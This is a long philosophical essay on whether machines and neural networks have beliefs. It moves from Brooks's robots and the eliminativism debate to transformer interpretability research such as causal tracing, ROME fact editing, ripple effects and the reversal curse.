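Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, wanted to do without the store of facts. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he described robots with no central model of the world and no central planner. He built them in layers that connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Brooks argued that the world could serve as its own model, since a robot can always sense it again.

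His group's robot Herbert collected drink cans from people's offices. One part of Herbert lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm that a can was there. The arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so Herbert would take a can that a person handed it as if it had found the can itself.

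Following McCarthy, we might say that Herbert believes something is between its fingers when the beam between them is broken. We would have much less reason to say it believes there is a can on the desk next door. Herbert kept almost no record of what it had sensed, so a can it had seen a few minutes earlier made little difference to what it did next.

### Which beliefs are missing?

Herbert and the thermostat therefore plausibly lack beliefs about absent things. A system can have such a belief only if something inside it persists after the thing is out of sight. Toto, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, could return to places it had visited because it set up a small process for each landmark and linked it to the processes for neighbouring landmarks. The linked processes were a lasting record that worked somewhat like a map but contained no sentences.

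The thermostat also lacks beliefs that require separate parts. It can't believe that the room is colder than the hall, or that if the room is cold then Grandpa is uncomfortable, because it has no part that can stand for the room across different thoughts. A designer could add these beliefs, but each would need its own state.

It is also hard to ascribe general beliefs to Herbert because its behaviour fits "cans are rubbish", "cans belong at the collection point" and "people like tidy desks" equally well, and nothing else it does favours one of them. When a machine can do so little, even McCarthy's preference for ascribing few beliefs counts against ascribing any of the three.

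McCarthy observed that the machines people had found useful to build also rarely had beliefs about beliefs. His thermostat doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot. His heating system couldn't turn off the hot water and didn't know that it couldn't. He wanted a better system to detect when an action had failed and report it.

The chess program is less limited, at least within chess. It represents positions that haven't occurred yet, so it can expect to lose a rook in three moves. But it doesn't represent its own style of play, so it can't believe that it brings its queen out too early, even if it loses many games by doing so.

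None of this shows that the missing beliefs require sentences. Toto could keep track of absent places without any. Combining beliefs, generalising and thinking about one's own beliefs all seem to need a lasting structure with reusable parts, and sentences are the best-understood example. Neural networks are the obvious place to look for another, because they store a lot of information without a list of sentences.

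## Do neural networks have beliefs if they store no separate sentences?

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. To find a unit's activation, the computer multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection between them. It then adds the results to the unit's bias, which is another number, and applies a fixed function to the total. Some units take the input, some give the output, and hidden units lie in between. Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time to reduce errors in the output. Every example can change all the weights, so after training each weight reflects many examples. No part of the network has to correspond to a single fact in the way that color(snow, white) does in the list program.

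Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a neural network that stores no separate sentences, people have no beliefs. Connectionism is the project of explaining the mind with neural networks, and eliminativism is the view that beliefs don't exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon defended only the conditional claim and thought it was too early to tell whether human memory does work this way. They expected some readers to conclude instead that, since people obviously have beliefs, their minds can't be networks of this kind.

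### Propositional modularity

Their argument begins with what people ordinarily assume when they explain each other's behaviour. Philosophers call this body of assumptions folk psychology. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it includes three claims about beliefs, which together they call propositional modularity:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
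- Beliefs have meanings, and we predict what people will do from those meanings. Someone who believes that snow will delay the train, and then learns that it has snowed, will typically expect a delay.
- Beliefs cause other beliefs and actions, and one belief can be at work while another is idle.

Their example of the last claim is Inspector Clouseau questioning a butler. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is normally a fact about which belief he used. He may have known for months that the hotel was closed and still have caught the lie by thinking only of the train.

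Programs that store sentences fit this description. When the list program works out the colour of grass, it uses the entry about vegetation and not the one about the sky, and a programmer could have it print the entries it used.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, doubts that people gain and lose each belief entirely independently of the others. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. But she accepts that folk psychology assumes something close to propositional modularity.

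### Two small networks

To show what a memory without this property would look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network to classify sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, of which ten were true and six false. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. With every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, that makes 68 weights and 5 biases. The first eight inputs encoded the animal and the last eight encoded what it was supposed to have:

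| Proposition | Animal | Feature | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | 0 (false) |

Training stopped when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The output was also correct for two propositions outside the training list, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

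Network B had the same training as Network A, plus one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In the list program, an extra fact is an extra line. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no single difference could be identified as the one about fish eggs. McCarthy had made the same complaint about nerve nets. Because many weights help produce every answer, and each weight carries information about many propositions, Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition helped produce a particular answer.

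The comparison is weaker than it looks because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would probably differ throughout as well. A better test would start with the finished Network A, train it on the proposition about fish eggs, and measure how much its weights had to change. Researchers now do something close to this when they edit facts in transformers.

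Ramsey and colleagues drew a second conclusion from the pair. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. The weights and biases of these networks have nothing in common that could form the basis of a scientific law. Folk psychology, however, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can generalise about.

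Two computers running the list program may also have nothing in common at the level of circuits, but we still say they share an entry about snow. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated this objection and limited their argument to networks meant as theories of memory itself, excluding those meant to show how brain tissue might implement a store of sentences. Their argument therefore works only if no correct higher-level description of the network includes separate beliefs.

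Large language models have removed the doubt, raised by Dennett and other critics, that such networks could grow from a couple of dozen propositions to thousands. But Network A is still a poor candidate for a believer. It can't use "Dogs have fleas" to infer anything else, so it fails the test of inferential integration that Stich himself had proposed in 1978. Because it never draws one conclusion from another, we also can't ask which belief led it to a conclusion, as folk psychology does with Clouseau. The demonstration does show a way of storing information that a larger system that reasons and acts might share.

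### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Separate beliefs might be found in the activity of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own pattern of four values, and several people suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that this pattern is the belief.

They answered that the patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things, but a network has only one pattern at a time, and only while the input is present. "Cats have gills" also produces a pattern, although the network classifies it as false, so a pattern is more like having a proposition in mind than believing it.

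The next suggestion was that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions do last, as sugar stays soluble even while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the dispositions can't act separately, because the same weights underlie all of them. If Clouseau's memory were a network like theirs, nothing in it would correspond to his disposition about the train acting while his disposition about the hotel was not.

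Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already given a reason not to expect concepts in single units. He held that the numbers in a network correspond to features much finer than the concepts people consciously use. McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, found such a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to explore. Smolensky compared traditional models of the mind to classical mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that this comparison may not help eliminativism, because it is far from clear that quantum mechanics showed that the things classical mechanics described don't exist.

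Egan makes a similar point with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The laws of biochemistry probably include no term for the particular complex of molecules that makes up this gene, yet the gene causes the disease. In the same way, she argues, a belief could cause an action even if no law about networks included a term for the state that realises it. She also finds a gap in the argument. Its premise is that no separate part of the network represents a proposition, and its conclusion is that the representation has no effects, but a representation spread over many connections could still have effects.

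The gap is real, but the gene is more separate than her argument needs it to be. Geneticists can point to the stretch of DNA where the healthy and harmful forms differ by a single letter, but nobody could point to anything comparable in Network A.

### Separate effects from shared weights

The philosopher Andy Clark thought we could tell whether a belief caused an action without finding where the brain stores it. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes Clark's proposal, which is to ask what would have happened without the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They wouldn't have dialled if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but they would have dialled even if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, only the belief about the crash was a cause of the call, however the brain stores the two beliefs.

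Stich objected that Clark's test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau caught the lie by thinking of the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so by the test the belief about the train wasn't a cause. The deletion test on the colour programs has the same weakness when two entries can each supply an answer. A programmer can then check a record of the entries used, but for a network Clark would need some substitute for that record.

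Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, understood Ramsey and colleagues to claim that when the connections encoding one representation are active, everything else encoded in those connections is active too. They offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network where one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the connections.

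An even smaller network, with two inputs, one output and no hidden units, shows that this is possible. Its output is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. The input (1, 1) stands for the question whether P is true, and (1, −1) for the question whether Q is true. An output of 1 means "yes", and 0 means "no opinion".

| Stored | First weight | Second weight | Output for P | Output for Q |
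|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Q | ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| P and Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Both facts use both weights, but subtracting Q's numbers from the total deletes Q and leaves P as it was. Q is also idle, in a clear sense, when somebody asks about P. It adds ½ − ½ = 0 to the answer, even though the connections that carry it are active.

Subtracting one of the two contributions has the same effect as deleting an entry from a list, and we accept this kind of evidence for the list program. That is a reason to think the contributions don't exist only in our arithmetic, even though the machine stores just the totals, 1 and 0.

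The example works because the two codes are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them place by place and adding the results gives zero. Two weights leave room for only two such codes, so a third fact would disturb the others. The codes in Network A overlap a great deal. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each contain eight 1s and share six of them. Hidden units complicate matters further because the contributions no longer simply add up. Shared weights therefore don't rule out separate effects, but only investigating a given trained network could establish whether it has them.

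Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if somebody discovered a hidden system of separate encoding, and said it was up to their critics to show that one was likely. They had no strong reason to expect one when they wrote.

### What talk of belief commits us to

Another group of critics denied that folk psychology assumes anything about how the mind stores information. Dennett, the best-known example, holds that beliefs are patterns in what a system does, as the chess program's fondness for its queen is a pattern in its play. If so, no discovery about weights could show that something which behaves like a believer has no beliefs. Bogdan (2015) argues that folk psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, not a theory of how the mind works. Egan, more moderately, agrees that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour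 and denies only that ordinary talk about beliefs specifies how the brain or mind realises them.

These critics still have to make sense of the question about Clouseau, since people ask such questions. They can say that the answer depends on his further behaviour. If a sergeant mentions that the hotel has reopened and Clouseau replies that it makes no difference, he was probably relying on his belief about the train. Sometimes no further behaviour would favour either belief. An interpretationist can then accept that the question has no answer, but it would be strange to conclude from this that Clouseau has no beliefs about trains.

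Strict modularity would also cause trouble for minds that store sentences. Egan points out that such a mind can't store a separate sentence for everything a person believes, so it would have to derive many of them, probably including the one about zebras and overcoats. Until it derives that sentence, it has no separate item that could be active or idle. If belief required such an item, people wouldn't have believed this about zebras before deriving it, even if Fodor was right about the language of thought.

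Even if neural networks do conflict with folk psychology, it isn't obvious that we should conclude there are no beliefs. Chemists concluded that phlogiston didn't exist when they gave up the theory that burning things release it, but astronomers who gave up Ptolemy's theory concluded only that he had been wrong about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because nothing in their networks was similar enough to a belief, but they called this a judgement call.

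Stich soon lost confidence in that judgement. The step from "folk psychology is mistaken" to "there are no beliefs" needs a theory of what words refer to. If a word refers only to things that fit everything a theory says about them, hardly anything exists, since every theory contains mistakes. If a word keeps its reference however mistaken the theory is, as Lycan's view seemed to allow, phlogiston exists and is oxygen. In 1990 Stich and his co-authors had hoped for a correct theory somewhere in between, but he came to suspect that there is no correct theory for cases like this, and that "there are no beliefs" is very likely neither true nor false.

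### Thinking that Mary loves John

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made a different argument against connectionism in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988). People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and Fodor's language of thought was meant to explain it. A network with one unit for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John" could just as easily have had only one of them. So, they argued, a network either leaves systematicity unexplained or has representations with sentence-like parts, in which case it merely implements a language of thought.

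The argument concerns what someone can think, not what they believe, since a person can have the thought that Mary loves John without believing it. It still matters for belief, because believing something requires being able to think it. A network that treated every thought as an unstructured whole would be limited in the same way as the thermostat.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had made many attempts to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky developed the best-known method, which he called tensor products. Each name and each role gets a list of numbers. To put a name in a role, one multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, and the whole thought is the sum of the results. In a tiny version that leaves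 the verb fixed:

```
Names:   John  = (1, 1)      Mary  = (1, -1)
Roles:   lover = (1, 1)      loved = (1, -1)

John as lover          1    1    1    1
Mary as loved          1   -1   -1    1
John loves Mary        2    0    0    2

Mary as lover          1    1   -1   -1
John as loved          1   -1    1   -1
Mary loves John        2    0    0   -2
```

Neither total has a separate place for John, but the network can still recover who loves whom. To find the lover in the first thought, it multiplies each number in the first pair, (2, 0), by the matching number in the code for "lover" and adds the products, which gives 2. The second pair, (0, 2), also gives 2, so the result is (2, 2), which is twice the code for John. For the second thought, the same steps give (2, −2), which is twice the code for Mary.

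Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this isn't real structure. When a written sentence is in memory, the word "John" is in memory too and can affect what happens next. The vector (2, 0, 0, 2) contains no "John", so the word can't affect anything until somebody extracts it. But a network can use the parts without extracting them. In the same year, David Chalmers trained a network to convert compressed codes for active sentences into codes for the matching passive ones without first unpacking the words.

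A stronger form of the objection is that networks can be systematic but don't have to be. This is true, but it is also true of programs that store sentences. A programmer could write one that accepts loves(John, Mary) and rejects loves(Mary, John). Both kinds of theory need a further explanation of why human minds are systematic.

Training may be part of the explanation for trained networks. In "Scaling can lead to compositional generalization" (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug trained standard networks on tasks built from shared components and tested them on new combinations. Larger networks with more data learned to handle the new combinations, as long as the training examples covered the range of tasks well enough. When a network succeeded, a simple linear calculation could recover the components from its hidden activations. So networks can acquire reusable parts without a designer building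 them in. These tasks were much simpler than language, and the researchers acknowledge that even the most capable models often fail to combine things they have learned. Language models now have no trouble with John and Mary, but this is weak evidence about new cases because their training data includes an enormous number of sentences in which people swap roles.

### Three ways out

One can still defend the strong version of Smith's hypothesis by saying that networks have no beliefs. But if human memory also stores its information in shared connections with no separate items, the same reasoning implies that people have no beliefs either. Most philosophers would rather give up propositional modularity than accept that.

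The strong version could also still be true if trained networks contain separate, sentence-like states that are hard to see in the weights. Reusable components in the activations are some evidence for such states, but not enough to establish them. A network could have reusable representations of fish and eggs without having a lasting, separately removable state that represents the fact that fish have eggs.

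The remaining possibility is that belief doesn't require such states. A network could then believe that fish have eggs because of how it answers, reasons and acts, even if the information were spread through all its weights. If any network does believe and know things in this way, the strong version is false, and the list program's separate sentences made it easy to inspect and correct but aren't necessary for having beliefs.

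## Are the facts located inside transformers separate beliefs?

Since Ramsey and colleagues' paper, researchers have looked for separately stored facts in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They mostly study factual associations, which link a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is located in" and "Paris". If researchers can find the weights behind one association and change them without disturbing the others, transformers are more like the list program than we would expect from Network A.

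### How a transformer gets from "Tower" to "Paris"

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a series of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019. In each layer, two blocks add something to the vector at every position:

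- The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens.
- The feed-forward block is a small network with one row of hidden units, much like Network A, and it works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token, "in", into probabilities, and "Paris" should get the highest.

Information moves only forwards through the text, so the vector at "Tower" can't depend on the later words "is in". The model must therefore retrieve any information about the tower at that position without using the words that determine which fact is relevant.

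Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that feed-forward blocks work as a kind of memory. They call the weights into a hidden unit its key and the weights out of it its value. A block's output is then, apart from a constant,

(match with key 1) × value 1 + (match with key 2) × value 2 + …

We compute the match between the incoming vector and a key by multiplying their corresponding entries, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

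Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the texts that activated each one most strongly. Human experts found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to phrases about being part of something. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that key-value memories are almost as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break activations into readable components.

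But a readable key isn't a belief, since a topic such as "television shows" is neither true nor false. The memories also usually act in combination. A typical text activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory in it.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how the blocks cooperate. For the Eiffel Tower, their account gives three steps:

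1. At "Tower", the early feed-forward blocks add information about the Eiffel Tower, of which its city is only one item.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is in", to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to pick out "Paris" from the information at "Tower".

They tested this account on GPT-2 XL and a larger model, GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. When they blocked information from the subject from reaching the last position in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking information from the other words had its largest effect in earlier layers, lowering the probability by 35 to 45 percent.

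To examine the first step, they checked which words the vector at the subject's last token pointed to. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Removing the contributions of ten early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL reduced the share of words related to the subject by about 88 percent, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

In GPT-2 XL, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's vector pointed to, and in the third step attention moved it to first place. In about 30 percent of these cases, the weights of a single attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) also linked the subject to the answer. Some of the information about a fact therefore seems to be in the attention weights.

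Models also differ in which components they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT-style models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find the places that matter most for a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same sentence through a model three times:

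1. In a normal run, they record the vector at every token and layer.
2. In a second run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, so that the model loses track of which subject it is and "Paris" becomes less likely.
3. In a third run, they add the noise again but put back one of the vectors from the first run.

If putting back a vector makes "Paris" likely again, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

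Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the contributions of feed-forward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

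### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues tested this conclusion by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second half of a feed-forward block as a single memory that holds many associations at once. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it goes through three steps:

1. Find the key by averaging the activity of the hidden units at "Tower" over a set of texts that end with "The Eiffel Tower".
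2. Find a new value. ROME searches for an output that, if the block produced it at "Tower", would make "Rome" very likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in", while hardly changing how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change the weights so that the key produces the new value, and so that other keys produce nearly what they did before.

If W is the old table of weights and k is the key, the new table is

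W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys usually occur, and Λ is proportional to the difference between the value we want and the value W currently gives. The change is "rank-one" because each of its rows is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

A two-weight network like the one that stored P and Q shows the idea, with the keys as its inputs. An output of 1 means Paris and −1 means Rome. The edit has to lower the output for the Eiffel Tower by 2, which it can do by subtracting 1 from each weight:

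| Subject | Key | Output with weights (1, 0) | Output with weights (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | 1, Paris | −1, Rome |
| Louvre | (1, −1) | 1, Paris | 1, Paris |
| Notre-Dame | (1, 0) | 1, Paris | 0, neither |

The edit changes both weights, but the Louvre's stored location is still Paris because its key is orthogonal to the Eiffel Tower's. Notre-Dame's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit damages the information about Notre-Dame's location. A real block has thousands of hidden units, so it can hold many more keys that hardly overlap.

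To measure how well edits work, the researchers built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with reworded prompts and with prompts about similar subjects, whose answers the edit should not change. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred the new answer to the old one for the edited subject, or the old answer to the new one for similar subjects. "Fine-tuning" here means ordinary training of one layer on the new statement.

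| Model and method | Edited statement | Reworded | Neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so it is low if any of them is low. Fine-tuning got the new statement right but often changed the neighbours too, while ROME left them almost unchanged.

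On the project's website, Meng and colleagues use these results to distinguish knowing a fact from saying it. Someone who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also know that visiting it means travelling to Rome, and shouldn't conclude that every other tourist attraction is there. Their edited GPT-J gave directions from Berlin as if the tower were in Rome, and suggested Roman sights near it. Network A could do nothing like this. But most CounterFact scores only require the new answer to be more likely than one particular old answer, which is a weak test of whether a belief has changed.

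### From one edit to two million

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are small and old by current standards, and ROME was meant to edit only one fact at a time. According to *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ROME could make only about ten edits before the model's performance declined. MEMIT, a successor from the same group, could make thousands by spreading each change over several layers.

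Later methods can handle many more edits, though the results depend heavily on the method. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the method in *EvoEdit* (2025) scored 99.7 on the edited statements, 94.9 on rewordings and 70.0 on neighbours, roughly what ROME achieved with a single edit. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports that two earlier methods, HSE and AlphaEdit, fell to zero on all three measures after 10,000 successive edits to a LLaMA model. New edits failed, old edits disappeared, and the model lost things it had learned in training. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method still works after 500,000 edits on one dataset and 2 million on another, and that it beats its closest rival throughout the 500,000-edit run.

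*HoReN* (2026) compares editing methods on Llama-3.1-8B. GRACE did almost perfectly on the edited questions and left other answers unchanged, but it had practically no effect on rewordings. Its edits are clearly separate, but each is little more than a stored reply to one question, like a line in the instruction program. The method *HoReN* proposes kept its overall score above 0.95 out of 1 through 10,000 edits and also worked on rewordings.

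ROME adjusts many connections to change one fact, but a short calculation gives the adjustments. For simple facts, this answers much of McCarthy's complaint about nerve nets. But being able to edit a fact this way doesn't show that the model stored its original facts separately, because engineers designed methods like ROME to keep their changes from interfering with anything else.

### Editing a fact where it isn't

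If causal tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer, then edited that layer with ROME and measured how much closer the new answer's probability came to 1.

The tracing results were almost unrelated to the success of edits. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, edits were slightly less successful when tracing pointed more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

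ROME's average scores were above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. But they also repeated the test with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never accounted for more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success.

Meng and colleagues reported that the best layers for editing matched the layers that tracing identified, and the two roughly agree when averaged over many facts. But if each fact were stored in its own place, they should also match for each individual fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others.

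The list program allows the same thing. Suppose it stops at the first entry that fits, and somebody puts color(sky, blue) above color(sky, yellow). The answer changes to "blue", but the yellow entry is still there. So a successful edit shows that the new weights affect the answer, but not that they replaced the old fact. Hase and colleagues think tracing is still useful for a different question, which is where the model carries information while it processes a sentence.

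### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) made a bolder claim than Meng's, that individual hidden units store facts. They called these units knowledge neurons and looked for the ones that store facts such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Their editing method did badly on CounterFact. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one only 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent without any edit.

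*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) criticised the wider idea that feed-forward weights store knowledge. It showed that the same methods can find and edit weights behind grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. Nobody would call a model's preference for "these books" a belief about books. If the methods work equally well on grammar, their success can't by itself show that the weights for "Ottawa" express a belief about Canada. Those weights may only make "Ottawa" more likely after certain words.

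The criticism is strongest against single units. It's weaker against ROME's edit about the Eiffel Tower, because that edit affected the model's travel directions to the tower from Berlin as well as the next word after a fixed phrase. But the criticism means that the case for a belief has to rest on the range of an edit's effects, and that range has odd gaps.

### Consequences that don't follow

Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome should change other answers too. Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), and built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, RippleEdits, to test them. Its six categories cover cases like these:

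| Category | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Rome's landmarks include the Eiffel Tower. |
| Compositionality I | The Eiffel Tower is in Italy, because Rome is. |
| Compositionality II | The restaurant Le Jules Verne is in Rome, because it is in the Eiffel Tower. |
| Subject aliasing | "La tour Eiffel" is in Rome. |
| Preservation | If an edit adds a designer of the tower, its other designers are still its designers. |
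| Relation specificity | The tower still dates from 1889. |

The leading editing methods often failed to produce these results. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst on the two kinds of compositionality, which take two steps, and in other tests performance fell as the number of steps increased. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalisation as the hardest category and uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change along with the edited one, so part of the reasoning happens outside the model.

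The LessWrong post has simple examples of failure, mostly from GPT-2. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model continued "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". It once continued the second prompt with "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." Another edit changed Jeff Bezos's native language to French. It worked whenever his name was in the prompt, but the model gave Spanish as the native language of "the founder of Amazon".

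People also miss consequences of what they believe, as Ann did when she planned dinner without thinking of her sister's bus. But Ann could draw the conclusion once somebody asked, whereas the edited model gives the wrong answer even when asked directly.

Is this a fact about how transformers store beliefs or about how badly we edit them? One result from RippleEdits suggests that editing is much of the problem. The most successful method was simply to put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights alone. Models could therefore work out more of the consequences than the weight edits led to. A surgeon who altered one memory in a person's brain might also leave the person with contradictory opinions, and we wouldn't conclude that the person had no beliefs before the operation. (Training a model on many documents that take the new fact for granted is a less surgical way of changing it.)

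### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) taught models new facts through ordinary training rather than by editing the models directly. The training sentences described invented celebrities. Some of these people always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always with the description first (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). When a prompt reversed the order, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

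Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time.

The list program can use an entry in both directions, but the instruction program can't, and a trained transformer is more like the instruction program in this respect. ROME's edits also go in one direction, and Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits. What we think of as one belief about the Eiffel Tower may be at least two associations in the model.

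The reversal curse is a failure to recall facts from the weights. If the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt, a model can easily answer the reversed question. The curse therefore doesn't affect what the model can think, so it isn't a failure of systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. People have milder versions of the same problem. For example, someone who has practiced translating a list of foreign words in only one direction may find the other direction harder.

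The reversal curse also depends on training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps using the words on both sides. On one of the reversed tasks, GLM scored about 80 percent and Llama scored 0. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and also got much better results on reversed questions. The curse is therefore evidence about how certain models store facts, not about how every neural network must store them.

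### From Dallas to Austin

The best evidence on the other side comes from questions that need two facts. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks from more readable components, called features, and traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

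They then tested the middle step by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The answer changed to fit the new content, as with an altered entry in the colour list, which is good evidence that the features stand for US states.

The researchers could trace how this network reached its answer, so it makes some sense to ask what led it to its conclusion, as we did with Clouseau. But they also found a weaker, direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step one, so the answer had more than one cause. The tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

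The Texas features are also temporary activity, which Ramsey and colleagues refused to count as belief. The experiment shows that the model reached an intermediate conclusion and used it, but not that one removable set of weights holds the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

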